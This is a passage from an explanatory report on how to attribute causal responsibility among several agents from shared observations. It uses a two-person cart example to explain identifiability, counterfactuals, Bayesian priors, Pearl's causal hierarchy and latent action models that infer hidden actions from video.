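# Who caused the change? Attributing causal responsibility among several agents from shared observations

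## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

Attributing causal responsibility among several agents means working out, after an event, what each agent did, what difference it made, and how much of the result was due to each. An agent is anything that chooses among actions and can affect the scene, such as a person, a firm or a program. Separate logs for each agent make it easy to tell what each one did, but often there is only a shared observation, a record of everyone's combined effect that doesn't show who produced which part. Economists who study a market see prices and quantities, which buyers and sellers produce together, and an accident investigator sees a wreck. Kerkhove (2025), in *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems*, describes a self-driving car that still needs an attentive human at the wheel and crashes into a tree felled by a storm. The driver was distracted, the car should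 have coped by itself, and a tree on the road is unusual. Kerkhove argues that blaming the driver, the car or the storm requires first knowing what caused the collision, which is hard to settle when agents influence one another.

A much smaller case shows most of the difficulty. Ann and Bob stand behind a screen, each with a handle on the same cart. Each pushes forwards with 0, 1, 2 or 3 units of force, and the cart moves along a track by one mark for each unit of their combined force. An observer in front of the screen can see the cart and the track but not Ann or Bob, and sees the cart move 3 marks.

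### Three questions about the cart

A pair of numbers, Ann's push and Bob's, describes what each person did. A push of 2 from Ann and 1 from Bob would produce the observed movement, but so would 1 from Ann and 2 from Bob, among other pairs. The observer therefore cannot determine the two pushes from the movement alone.

To know how much difference each person made, we need to know more than how hard each one pushed. Suppose a camera behind the screen shows that Ann pushed 2 and Bob pushed 1. If Bob would have pushed 1 whatever Ann did, then Ann made a difference of 2. But perhaps Bob had orders to get the cart to the third mark, and was watching Ann's hands, ready to supply whatever she left out. In that case, if Ann had stood idle, Bob would have pushed 3 and the cart would have stopped in the same place, so Ann's effort made no difference to where it went. Footage of the actual pushes can't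 distinguish these two cases, because they differ only in what Bob would have done if Ann had stood idle, which never happened.

Who is responsible for how much? Go back to the simpler story, in which neither person reacts to the other, and put a glass at the third mark, where the cart will break it if it moves 3 or more. Without Ann's push the cart would have moved 1. Without Bob's it would have moved 2. The glass would have survived either way, so each of them made the whole difference between a broken glass and an intact one, even though Ann pushed twice as hard. Is that half each, two thirds and one third, or full responsibility for both? Nobody in this story lacks a fact about the pushes or about the differences they made, and the question is still open. (It gets worse if the glass stands at the first mark, where either push alone would have broken it and so neither person, taken singly,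 made any difference.)

### The causal terms

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations that give, for each variable the model explains, how its value comes about from its causes. Write *a* for Ann's push, *b* for Bob's and *m* for the movement. The cart's equation is

*m* = *a* + *b*

and in the story where Bob makes up the shortfall there is a further one, *b* = 3 − *a*. The equals sign has a direction here that it lacks in algebra. Rearranging the first equation to *a* = *m* − *b* is fine as arithmetic, but as a causal statement it is false: dragging the cart back along the track does nothing to how hard Ann pushed.

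The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) calls a variable endogenous if other variables in the model determine its value, and exogenous if its value comes from outside the model. Bob's push is exogenous when he ignores Ann and endogenous when he compensates for her. An *exogenous source* is a cause of change that the agent under study does not control. If the study is about Ann, Bob is an exogenous source, and so is a gust of wind *w* that changes the equation to *m* = *a* + *b* + *w*.

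An *intervention* sets a variable from outside. In the equations, it replaces the line for that variable with a fixed value and leaves every other line alone. In the encyclopedia's example, a gas grill's knob is set to high and the meat would come out well done. If someone forces the flame to low, the meat comes out rare but the knob stays at high, because changes travel only from causes to effects. On the cart, we could intervene by bolting Ann's handle so that *a* = 0. If Bob pushes 1 whatever Ann does, the cart moves 1. If he makes up the shortfall, his equation still holds and the cart moves 3.

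Bolting the handle differs from waiting for a run in which Ann happens to push 0. Suppose Ann and Bob both tire in the afternoon. When Ann is idle, Bob will usually be pushing weakly too, so anyone who compares those runs with the morning's will credit Ann with part of Bob's effort. Tossing a coin to decide when to bolt the handle removes the problem, and randomised trials in medicine use the same principle.

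A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened in a particular past run if one thing had been different. We work it out by keeping that run's background, making the change by an intervention, and solving the equations again. In a run where Ann pushed 2 and Bob, who does not react to her, pushed 1, the cart would have moved 1 if Ann had pushed 0. So "what difference did Ann make?" is a counterfactual question, and answering it requires both the pushes and the equations. This reading rules out reasoning backwards from effects to causes. "If the cart had moved only 1, Ann would have been pushing less" may be a sensible guess about Ann, but it does not describe what would happen if someone moved the cart by hand.

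The distinction between general and particular causal claims also matters for responsibility. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) illustrates it with the general claim that smoking causes cancer and the particular claim that Joe's smoking caused his cancer. An *actual cause* is a cause in the particular sense, an event that brought about this outcome in this case. The equation *m* = *a* + *b* still holds for a run in which Ann did all the work and Bob stood idle, so Bob's push appears in the equation even though he did not move the cart. Identifying actual causes therefore requires the equations, the actual values, and a definition of how to combine them, which philosophers have not agreed on.

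### What an observation can pin down

Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* if they predict exactly the same observations. For somebody who sees only the cart, Ann pushing with force 2 and Bob with force 1 is equivalent to Ann pushing with force 1 and Bob with force 2. The ambiguity remains even if the pushes vary from run to run, because swapping the two names in any account of how often Ann and Bob push with each force leaves the frequency of every total unchanged.

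A quantity is *identifiable* if it has the same value in every explanation that fits both the assumptions and unlimited data of the given kind. The sum of the two pushes is identifiable because it is 3 in every explanation of a movement of 3, but Ann's own push is not, because it varies across those explanations. Part of a model can therefore be identifiable even when the whole model is not.

There are grades in between. A quantity is *partially identified* if the data rule out some of its possible values and leave more than one. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of over two dozen terms for identification in econometrics, calls the surviving values the identified set. The cart can produce every grade:

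| Movement seen | Values left for Ann's push | Status of Ann's push |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | identifiable |
| 5 | 2 or 3 | partially identified |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | no value ruled out |

The bottom row is the case at hand, and it is the worst one. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) labels it "no identifying information" and distinguishes it from partial identification. The observer still learns something about Ann's and Bob's pushes together, because only four of the sixteen pairs that were possible beforehand add up to the observed movement of 3. But those four pairs include every possible value of Ann's push, so the observation rules out none of them.

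Lewbel argues that identification always requires a model, even in a randomised experiment, where the usual analysis assumes that subjects do not drop out selectively or affect one another. In the cart example, we already assume that pushes add up. A stronger assumption can determine how hard each person pushed. If Ann always pushes exactly one unit harder than Bob, a movement of 3 means that she pushed 2 and he pushed 1. But the rival assumption that Bob always pushes one unit harder than Ann fits every observation of the cart equally well, so support for either assumption has to come from other evidence.

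### Too little data, or the wrong kind

People often respond to an unanswered question by collecting more data. Whether this helps depends on why the question is unanswered.

Suppose Ann and Bob repeat the same pushes on every run, and the observer reads the track through a dirty window. Each reading is off by about one mark, and the errors are independent and average out to zero. A single reading of 4 is weak evidence about the true movement. The typical error of an average is about one mark divided by the square root of the number of readings, so it is about a tenth of a mark after a hundred readings and a hundredth after ten thousand. This is sampling error, and enough data of the same kind can make it as small as the observer needs. After ten thousand readings, the observer can be practically certain that the movement is 3, but knows no more about Ann's push than before the first reading.

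Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separated the two problems by supposing that we know the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample could supply. Any question that remains open under that assumption is open for some reason other than sample size.

The example Koopmans used has buyers and sellers in place of Ann and Bob. Price *p* and quantity *q* settle where demand meets supply, and both curves shift about for reasons nobody observes. Leaving out constants and choosing easy numbers, let the true equations be

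demand: *q* + *p* = *u*
supply: *q* − *p* = *v*

where *u* and *v* are the unseen shifts. Demand falls by one unit for each unit rise in price, and supply rises by one. Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows this, adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, and announces the result as demand. Mixing them in the proportions two fifths and three fifths gives a false supply equation to go with it:

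false demand: *q* + *p*/3 = (2*u* + *v*)/3
false supply: *q* − *p*/5 = (2*u* + 3*v*)/5

Now demand falls by only a third of a unit and supply rises by only a fifth. The false curves slope the right way, and every price and quantity that satisfies the true pair also satisfies the false pair. Koopmans writes that the deceit "cannot be discovered by statistical analysis of any number of observations". An extra assumption about the unseen shifts could reveal it, for instance that those in demand are independent of those in supply.

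This is why Lewbel puts identification logically before estimation. If a quantity is not identifiable, it has no consistent estimator, meaning no method whose estimates approach the true value as the sample grows. A large dataset can even make matters worse, because it gives a very precise estimate of the total, and people can easily carry that confidence over to the parts.

More observations of the cart's movement can't determine how hard Ann pushes, but a different kind of data can. A force gauge on her handle would measure her push directly. Bolting her handle in place would also work, under two assumptions. If the cart moves 1 with Ann's handle fixed at 0, then Bob pushes 1, and Ann must supply the other 2 in ordinary runs. This inference requires that Bob push the same whether or not the bolt is in, and that the pushes be constant from run to run. If they vary, bolting the handle shows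 how Bob tends to push, but not how hard he pushed on a particular earlier run. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) builds this dependence on the available data into its definition of equivalence, which is always relative to a list of available interventions and a fixed way of measuring the results. Ann's push is therefore unidentifiable for an observer who can only watch the cart, but not necessarily for one who can intervene or take other measurements.

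### Causing, being to blame and being liable

The word "responsible" has at least three meanings. This report is about causal responsibility, which is whether, and how far, an agent's action brought about the outcome.

Moral responsibility requires more than causing an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame. A young child can also cause an outcome before having the capacities that would make blame appropriate. If Ann had good reason to think the track was clear, blaming her would be odd, even though her push did just as much to break the glass.

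Legal liability is the duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer may be liable for harm that an employee does at work, so the owner of the cart might have to pay for the glass without having touched a handle. Unlawful possession of a firearm is an offence even if nobody gets hurt. But a person who causes harm by lawful conduct will usually owe nothing.

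Lagnado and colleagues open their article with a real case that shows how these ideas differ. After a five-hour siege in London, three police marksmen shot and killed a barrister who had aimed a gun at officers. The post-mortem found three wounds, any one of which could have killed him. The marksmen caused the death, and the inquest ruled that they had fired lawfully. The jury criticised the police's handling of the siege, including their failure to consider letting the man's wife or a close friend speak to him, but decided that none of these shortcomings had contributed to his death. His family and friends disagreed, because they thought a conversation with his wife might have ended the siege. That is a claim about what would have happened if the two had spoken, and no recording of the siege could settle it.

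## Why one observed change fits several explanations

An observer who sees a cart move and wants to know who pushed it must reason backwards from the result to the actions that caused it. This is called *inverse inference*, and a shared observation may not be enough to settle it. Actions, together with exogenous sources such as wind, produce a physical change, which a camera, an instrument or somebody's eyes then turn into an observed change. At either step, different inputs can produce the same output. When they do, more than one set of actions fits what the observer saw.

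Few people would dispute the first two premises. The third depends on the scene. For the cart, a camera behind the screen pointed at both handles would make it false. Inverse inference therefore does not always fail, and it is useful to find out where different inputs merge in a given scene.

### From actions to pictures and back

Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, write the two steps as a pair of maps. Their interest is in programs that watch unlabelled video and learn codes for the unseen actions in it, but the formulation fits any scene. Let *s* be the state of the scene beforehand, *a* the action, and *ξ* everything the agent does not control. Then the physical change Δ*s* and the observed change Δ*x* are

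Δ*s* = *F*(*s*, *a*, *ξ*)
Δ*x* = *R*(*s*, Δ*s*, *ξ*)

*F* describes the physics of the scene, and *R* describes how the scene is turned into a picture. The uncontrolled sources appear in both equations because some act on the scene and others only on the picture. For example, wind moves the cart, while a panning camera makes a stationary cart seem to move. With several agents, *a* can stand for all their actions, or for one agent's action with the other agents' actions included in *ξ*.

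To get from Δ*x* back to *a*, the observer has to undo *R* and then undo *F*. Undoing *R* fails if two different physical changes look alike:

*R*(*s*, Δ*s*, *ξ*) = *R*(*s*, Δ*s*′, *ξ*), with Δ*s* ≠ Δ*s*′

Undoing *F* fails if different combinations of action and outside influence have the same physical result:

*F*(*s*, *a*, *ξ*) = *F*(*s*, *a*′, *ξ*′), with (*a*, *ξ*) ≠ (*a*′, *ξ*′)

Nam and colleagues compare this to squaring a number. Both 1 and −1 have the square 1, so someone who knows only the square cannot recover the number. (They do know its size, though, and can rule out 2.)

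Both failures can happen at once. Suppose the observer has only a photograph of the track, and its frame ends just past the third mark. If the cart moved 4, 5 or 6 marks, the photograph shows an empty track, and six pairs of pushes could have produced that result. A bystander who saw the cart stop at the fourth mark could fix the failure of *R*, but three pairs would remain possible, because Ann and Bob could have pushed 1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1.

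Nam and colleagues conclude that, without supervision or built-in assumptions, there is "no principled basis" for deciding which part of a visible change belongs to the action. This is true of what the equations allow, but how much it matters depends on how far apart the rival explanations are. For example, if every explanation that fits put Ann's push between 1.9 and 2.1, nobody would need to choose among them.

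### Invisible changes

In still air, four pairs of pushes fit a movement of 3. When there is wind, it can add one mark, take one away or do nothing.

| Effect of the wind | What the pushes must total | Possible pushes (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) |
| 0 | 3 | (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 0) |
| +1 | 2 | (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0) |

There are now ten possible explanations instead of four. Even the total of the two pushes, which was identifiable in still air, could now be 2, 3 or 4. A wind gauge would make the total identifiable again.

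When effects add up, as they do here, linear algebra gives the full list of changes that an observer cannot see. Write the actions as a list **a** and the measurements as a list **m**. The effect matrix *B* records how much one unit of each action adds to each measurement, so that

**m** = *B***a**

If a change **n** in the actions satisfies *B***n** = 0, then *B*(**a** + **n**) = *B***a** + *B***n** = *B***a**, so the measurements stay the same. The set of all such changes is the *null space* of *B*. For the cart in still air, *B* is the single row [1 1], and its null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1), in which Ann pushes harder by some amount and Bob pushes less by the same amount. Adding whole-number multiples of (1, −1) to (2, 1) gives the other three pairs and no others within the permitted range. With wind as a third unknown, *B* is [1 1 1] and its null space has two independent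 directions, because the wind can also offset a change in Ann's push.

The number of independent invisible directions equals the number of unknown contributions minus the number of independent measurements. A second camera recording the cart's movement adds another row [1 1] to *B*, which leaves the null space unchanged. But if the handles are on the left and right sides, unequal pushes also twist the cart by *a* − *b*. Measuring the twist adds the row [1 −1], which makes any nonzero change in the pushes visible. A movement of 3 with a twist of 1 means that Ann pushed 2 and Bob pushed 1.

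*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a dice game in which the players see only the sum and the difference of two rolls. A difference of zero fits six outcomes, from a pair of ones to a pair of sixes. If the sum is also 2, only the pair of ones fits.

### What prior expectations add

Most observers have some idea beforehand of who is likely to push hard. A Bayesian observer expresses that idea as a *prior*, a probability for each explanation before the observation, and then multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observed movement under that explanation. All four pairs predict a movement of 3 with certainty, so their relative probabilities do not change. If (2, 1) was three times as probable as (1, 2) before the cart moved, it is still three times as probable afterwards.

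The observer does still learn something about the two pushes together, and a version with bell curves shows how much. Let the pushes take any value, and let the observer hold independent Gaussian priors about them, each centred on 1. The variance, which measures uncertainty, is 1 for Ann's push and 3 for Bob's. The observer expects a movement of 2 and sees 3, so there is a surprise of 1 to divide between two people. Bayes' rule divides it in proportion to the prior variances:

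estimate of Ann's push = 1 + 1/(1 + 3) × (3 − 2) = 1.25
estimate of Bob's push = 1 + 3/(1 + 3) × (3 − 2) = 1.75

The observer attributes most of the surprise to Bob because they were less sure about him to begin with. Swapping the two variances also swaps the estimates, to 1.75 for Ann and 1.25 for Bob, even though the cart moves the same way. The observation fixes only the total, so how it is divided between Ann and Bob depends on the prior.

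The remaining variance is 0.75 for each push, down from 1 for Ann's and 3 for Bob's. Measuring the same movement again would not reduce it further, because the observer already knows the total exactly. The two estimates must add up to that total, so if the estimate for Ann is half a unit too low, the one for Bob is half a unit too high.

This arithmetic is a special case of a rule called the Kalman gain, which also handles noisy measurements and correlated priors. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* uses the rule to model how animals learn from several cues, replacing a fixed learning rate with one that differs from cue to cue.

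Microsoft's TrueSkill system uses similar arithmetic to rate online game players from match results. *Evaluating Team Skill Aggregation in Online Competitive Games* (2021) describes how it adds up the members' ratings to rate a team and scales each player's correction by the variance of that player's rating. If a veteran with a well-established rating and a newcomer win together, the newcomer's rating moves more, regardless of who contributed more to the win. The classic version uses only the teams' final standings. According to Microsoft, TrueSkill 2 also uses players' individual scores to weight their contributions, and works out a new player's skill much faster. It is faster because it uses a different kind of data about the same matches.

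Assigning a probability to each possible action does not establish which action somebody took. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models that handle images and text to play games such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. After each move, the model compares the situations before and after and scores every possible action as a candidate cause. Liu and colleagues call the inferred action "a model-internal explanation" and distinguish it from the true label, which they also have because the program logs its own moves. They reward the model when the logged move scores higher than every other action. An outside observer could produce the same kind of scores but would have no log to check them against.

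### When every action is on record

Removing the screen and filming both handles would show the pushes, but not whether Bob was compensating for Ann, and a longer film may not settle that. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general result about this gap, the *causal hierarchy theorem*. Their hierarchy, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three layers. "Seeing" covers how often things occur together, "doing" covers what happens under interventions, and "imagining" covers counterfactuals.

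Their example is a medical one. Half of a group of patients receive a treatment and half recover. Treated patients recover exactly as often as untreated ones, so each of the four combinations of treatment and outcome makes up a quarter of the group. At least three mechanisms produce these figures:

- The treatment does nothing.
- The treatment would save a quarter of the patients, but in the ordinary course of things those patients never receive it, and they die.
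- The treatment reverses everyone's fate. Half of the patients recover only with it, and the other half only without it.

| Mechanism | Recovery if everyone is treated | Recovery if nobody is treated | Would a treated patient who died have lived without treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | No |
| Would save patients who never get it | 3/4 | 1/2 | No |
| Reverses everyone's fate | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |

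Observational data cannot distinguish the three mechanisms, no matter how much is collected. A randomised trial would identify the second, because 3/4 of the treated patients would recover under it. But the trial would give identical results for the other two, even though the treatment killed the patient who took it and died under one of them and not under the other. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that who or what is to blame for the death depends on this difference.

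The theorem generalises the example. For every structural causal model, another model produces the same observations but predicts different results for interventions. For almost every model, another matches it on all observations and interventions but not on all counterfactuals. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

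There are exceptions. If a fair coin decides *X*, and *Y* always copies *X* even when someone sets *X* by hand, then experiments settle every counterfactual about the pair. People build machines to behave this way, and real mechanisms are not drawn from a smooth distribution, so such cases need not be rare in practice even though the theorem gives them probability zero. The theorem also guarantees only that some question at the higher layer stays open, which need not be the one an investigator is asking. Bareinboim and colleagues add that the theorem does not rule out causal inference in general, because partial knowledge of the mechanism, such as which variables affect which, can often supply the missing information.

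In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) write that structural causal models are "almost never identifiable from data", so they try to explain single events rather than recover the whole model. The background factors in each event are still unobserved, so the explanation has to average over the ones that fit the evidence.

When data can't settle a question at the bottom of the hierarchy, they can also leave questions higher up unsettled. In hospital records, for example, the patient's physiology and the process of care both shape the entries. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) derives limits on separating the two, using only claims about what the records show. If the data don't determine a conditional probability, they also don't determine any intervention effect that equals it under the assumed causal diagram. The same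 limits therefore apply to the causal question without further proof.

An explanation can fit every observation and still be wrong, as an experiment with neural networks shows. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 60,000 images of coloured handwritten digits in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from labels based on shape in 26% of cases, as often as labels based on hue did. Because shape and hue had varied together in the unedited images, the networks' accuracy on those images could not show which of the two they used.

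Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that more images of the original kind cannot remove this kind of error. A learner that has only the observations must give the same answer whichever of the models that fit the data is true. For at least one of the two such models that disagree most about interventions, its error is therefore at least half their disagreement. Interventions do help. The researchers' method looks for an edit on which the remaining candidate models disagree, makes that edit, discards the candidates that predicted the result incorrectly, and repeats. It needed an average of 13.6 edits per image before the remaining candidates' predictions for every edit matched to within a set limit.

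The method guarantees a correct result only if the true explanation is among the candidates at the start. In some networks, every candidate relied on an internal unit that the computation bypassed, so the guarantee could fail without warning. Twenty random extra checks exposed the problem in 69% of the certificates in these cases. An investigator could likewise miss the true cause by never considering that a third person might have been behind the screen.

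### Which agent, and how many

The observer already knows that exactly two people were behind the screen. Suppose a reliable witness who could not see their faces adds that one pushed with a force of 2 and the other with a force of 1. The observer still doesn't know who pushed with which force. There are two ways to match two people to two different forces, six ways for three people, and 3,628,800 for ten. The cart's movement doesn't show which match is correct, and anyone who wants to hold Ann responsible needs to know that.

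Label ambiguity remains even in favourable conditions. Nam and colleagues note that, under much stronger assumptions than video alone provides, earlier mathematical results allow an observer to separate the hidden factors behind a change, though the order of the factors and the scale of each remain arbitrary. They do not claim that their own method achieves even this. Similarly, *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) recovers hidden actions from recordings of several people only up to a relabelling, which a few labelled examples can then fix.

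The number of agents can be just as uncertain. One person can move the cart 3 marks in one way, by pushing 3. Two people can do it in four ways, three in ten, and four in twenty. It may also have moved with nobody there at all. Schur gives the example of a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. The set may be faulty, or someone out of shot may be holding the remote control, and both stories can produce the same video. (In the mathematics that follows, Schur takes the number of possible actions as known.)

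Moltbook is a social network on which every account belongs to an AI agent that a person has set up. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from the site's first twelve days. They concluded that an outsider cannot tell whether an agent wrote a post of its own accord or its operator dictated it. For any post that an agent might have written unprompted, its operator could have privately instructed it to write the same text, in the same community, at the same time, so the same post may have one author or two.

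Both explanations are possible under this argument, but they need not be equally likely. Most people would think it unlikely that a person dictated a dull reply at four in the morning. Zerhoudi and colleagues also describe some partial evidence. An agent that responds to breaking news faster than a person could type an instruction probably acted alone, although a slow response proves nothing. Some posts leak details of the operator or the instructions.

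Groups are easier to compare than single posts. When the researchers sorted the agents by signals such as verified email and reputation, 52% of the low-scoring group had posted only once, compared with 18% of the high-scoring group. But they sorted the agents without using the hidden instructions, so we cannot infer from the difference what fraction of either group was being told what to post. If the platform disclosed the instructions, we could answer part of this question.

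### Should the simplest explanation win?

A scientist might object that this argument proves too much. Any finite set of facts fits endless theories, yet people still choose among them, usually by preferring the simplest. Nobody takes seriously the idea that eleven people were behind the screen and ten of them applied no force. The scientist could argue that the same common sense should help us choose among the remaining explanations.

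The objection has some technical support. Bareinboim and colleagues mention research that recovers parts of a causal diagram from observations alone by assuming, roughly, that the true structure is no more complicated than it needs to be to explain the data. Schur's method uses a similar rule, his "conservative principle", which attributes to the hidden actions only as much variation as is needed to explain the differences between people. Under his other assumptions, this rule provably finds the right answer.

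The causes a model identifies depend heavily on its other assumptions. *CausalWAM* (2026) studies models that learn which hidden features of a scene cause an agent's action. Without a constraint that favours few causes, a model can fit all the observations and actions perfectly while treating irrelevant features as causes. The constraint is meant to exclude those features, but it adds an assumption about how the agent acts that the model's other assumptions do not imply. If the agent responds to many features, a method that allows only a few will leave some of them out.

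Simplicity can also be defined in more than one way. On the cart, "as few people as possible" means that one person pushed 3 and the other did nothing, but it doesn't determine which person pushed. "As little squared effort as possible" gives 1.5 each, if fractions are allowed. Both rules sound reasonable, but they contradict each other. The second is equivalent to a Gaussian prior, since an observer who expects a push of zero from each person, and is equally unsure about both, also arrives at 1.5 each. Choosing a definition of simplicity means choosing a prior, and it needs the same kind of support as any other prior. Earlier runs with gauges on the handles would be good support for the first rule if they showed that one person usually did all the work.

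Choosing the simplest explanation can also be unfair to someone. In the medical example, the simplest mechanism is that the treatment does nothing, which clears it of a death it may have caused. People who benefit from looking uninvolved also have a reason to arrange matters so that the simplest explanation is false. The common-sense verdict on the eleven people is sound because we know a good deal about who stands behind screens, but we have no similar knowledge to help us choose between (2, 1) and (1, 2).

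### Two observers, one record

If priors decide the split, two careful people can study the same record and disagree. Takahashi (2026), in *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations*, gives a formal account of this and argues that people are too quick to put such disagreements down to stupidity or bad faith. The account separates an observer's model of the world, *W*, from an *inference profile* that governs how the observer uses it. The profile has four parts:

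- Reference is the weight given to different kinds of evidence, for example to logs that others can audit over hunches that they cannot.
- Exploration is how many rival explanations the observer keeps in play.
- Stabilization is how large a proposed revision must be before the observer accepts it.
- Horizon is how much long-term consequences count against immediate ones.

Two observers who share a model can therefore still reach different conclusions, because one may accept the first explanation that fits while the other keeps four under consideration. Observers may also have different models, which Takahashi suggests can result from differences in profile. What people choose to look at affects what they learn, so after enough years two observers may interpret the same new report using different beliefs about what causes what.

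Observers who share a model can resolve a disagreement by comparing and reconciling their profiles, but those with different models need an observation or an intervention for which the models make clearly different predictions. For example, one of the two Gaussian observers of the cart estimates Bob's push at 1.75 and the other at 1.25. If they bolt Ann's handle and Bob repeats his push regardless, the first observer expects the cart to move 1.75 marks and the second expects 1.25, so one run could show which estimate was closer.

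Takahashi illustrates the framework with a stylised contrast between cautious and enthusiastic camps in the debate over regulating AI, but leaves measuring real people's profiles for future work, so we don't know how much actual disagreement it explains. Takahashi rightly does not treat all conclusions as equally valid. In the cart example, two observers can reasonably differ over whether Ann pushed 1 or 2, but anyone who says that Ann and Bob both pushed 3 in still air is wrong, whatever their profile, because the cart would have moved 6.

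## Recovering hidden actions from observations alone

A video of someone playing a computer game shows the character jump, but not the button press that made it jump. Most online video similarly lacks a record of the actions behind what it shows. This is a problem for people who train robots and game-playing programs, because a program that learns by imitation normally needs each situation paired with the action somebody took in it. A *latent action model* is meant to infer the missing actions. It uses neural networks to compare successive frames of unlabelled video and produce a code, the *latent action*, which stands for whatever action caused the change. This is inverse inference applied to millions of frames, and it involves the same difficulty that the observer of the cart faced.

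### How a code comes to stand for an action

Most current models descend from LAPO, short for Latent Action Policies, which Schmidt and Jiang (2023) introduced in *Learning to Act without Actions*. For each pair of successive frames, training goes through three steps:

1. An inverse model receives the frame before the action, *o*, and the frame after it, *o*′, and outputs a code *z*.
2. A forward model receives *o* and *z*, but not *o*′, and outputs a prediction *ô*′ of the later frame.
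3. The training procedure adjusts both models to reduce the squared prediction error ‖*ô*′ − *o*′‖².

Without further constraints, the inverse model could copy the whole later frame into the code and the forward model could copy it back out. The error would be zero, but the code would reveal nothing about the action. LAPO guards against this by limiting how much information the code can hold, partly by making the inverse model choose from a small set of codes. The forward model already has the earlier frame, so the limited space is best used to describe what changed. If only the player's actions cause changes, naming the action is about the shortest description available. Schmidt and Jiang qualify this argument, saying it holds "at least in deterministic environments".

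Suppose Ann works the cart alone, and a camera photographs the track before and after each push. The cart starts at mark 4 and ends at mark 6. The forward model already receives the first photograph, so the code only needs to convey a movement of 2, and four codes cover everything Ann can do. The codes are matched to pushes arbitrarily, so someone needs a few labelled examples to work out which code stands for which push.

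Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on the 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark with procedurally generated levels. The codes often fell into clusters that closely matched the true actions, although training had used no action labels. The researchers then trained a policy to predict the expert player's code from the current frame, and used labelled examples to translate its output into button presses. With about 200 labelled transitions, the policy beat a program that had learned by trial and error over 4 million steps. Lachapelle (2025) proves in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* that LAPO's objective, with an added entropy term, identifies suitable representations of the actions under certain conditions.

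### When something else is moving

Now suppose Bob has his own cart on a second track, in view of the same camera. The two carts move independently, Ann's with a variance of 1 and Bob's with a variance of 4, and the code can hold only one number. If the code records Ann's movement, the forward model can't predict Bob's, and its average squared error is 4. If the code records Bob's movement, the error is only 1. Training reduces error, so the code ends up recording Bob's movement. An engineer who wanted Ann's actions could not detect this problem from the training error, which is lower than it would be if the code recorded Ann's movement.

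If Ann's cart had moved more than Bob's, the code would have described Ann, but only because her cart accounted for most of the change in the picture. LAPO's early successes came from scenes in which the agent did account for most of the change.

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested latent action learning on videos where not all the change comes from the agent's actions. They used the Distracting Control Suite, in which simulated bodies such as a running cheetah or a walking humanoid move in front of natural videos while the camera shakes and the body's colour shifts. Each of their four tasks had 5,000 recorded trajectories. LAPO did worse than imitating the few trajectories that had action labels and ignoring the unlabelled video.

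The limit on the code's size, which was meant to make the code capture the action, may make matters worse here because background motion can be easier to encode. Nikulin and colleagues therefore loosened the limit in their modified model, LAOM, which drops the fixed stock of codes and widens the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. LAOM also compares frames up to ten steps apart and predicts learned features of the next frame instead of its pixels. The researchers measured quality with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum fitted afterwards to predict the true action from the code, and found an eightfold improvement.

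They argue that the inverse model cannot distinguish what the agent controls from everything else, so the best hope is a wider code that captures the whole change, from which a probe can later extract the action. The improvement is therefore limited, because the code describes the scene and labels are still needed to identify which changes the agent caused. Policies built on this code performed up to twice as well as LAPO's, but only slightly better than plain imitation of the labelled examples.

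Using the labels while training the code itself helped much more. With true actions for 2.5% of the data, the policies performed 4.2 times as well on average and reached 0.44 of the score that imitation achieves with every action labelled. Adding more unlabelled video may not replace labels. Nikulin and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result that, when the distractions are correlated over time, learning what an agent controls can take exponentially more data from video than from recordings with actions.

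### Why the code has to carry the distraction

One could still hope that better training would fix the problem. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, show that for a simple class of models it cannot, because the fault lies in the objective. They write the later frame as

*o*′ = *o* + *q* + *ε*

where *q* is the change due to the agent's action and *ε* is the change due to everything else. To define the two parts, let *h*(*s*, *ξ*) be the picture produced by an agent in state *s* and surroundings in state *ξ*. Then

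*q* = *h*(*s*′, *ξ*) − *h*(*s*, *ξ*)
*ε* = *h*(*s*′, *ξ*′) − *h*(*s*′, *ξ*)

The first line measures the change from moving the agent while its surroundings stay still. The second measures the change from then moving the surroundings, with the agent already in its new state. They add up to the whole observed change because the middle picture cancels.

Lee and colleagues prove a proposition about models in which the inverse and forward parts are both linear. If the surroundings can vary the picture in every direction, then every model with the lowest possible prediction error has a code that depends on the new surroundings *ξ*′. The forward model receives only *o* and *z*, and *o* contains no information about *ξ*′. If the code does not depend on *ξ*′ either, the part of the picture that the code can influence still varies with *ξ*′, so some error remains there. A code that contains that part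 of the real next frame removes this error, so the original code was not the best.

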